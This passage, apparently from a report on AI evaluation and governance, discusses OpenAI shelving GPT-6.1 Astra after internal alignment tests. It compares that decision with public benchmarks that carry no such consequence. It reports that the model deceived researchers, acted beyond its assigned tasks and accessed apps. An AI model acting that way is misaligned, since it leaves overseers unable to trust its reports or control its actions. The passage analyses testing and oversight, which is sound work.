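In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1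 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

This is one of the clearest cases of a test changing what a developer did. The decision was also a loss for OpenAI, which had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says stricter requirements are slowing its releases. There is no comparable case for the public benchmarks described above. For example, low fairness scores on COMPL-AI did not oblige anyone to withdraw a model.

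The difference is mainly in who controlled the decision. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and could stop the release, so a failure had an immediate consequence. That control would also let it lower the standard next time. The accounts describe kinds of misconduct without giving a metric or a limit, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. They also concern deception and unauthorised actions, and do not indicate that a poor result on fairness or explainability would have stopped the release.

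OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Publishing both models' results on the same tests would show whether the newer one behaved better or was judged by a different standard.
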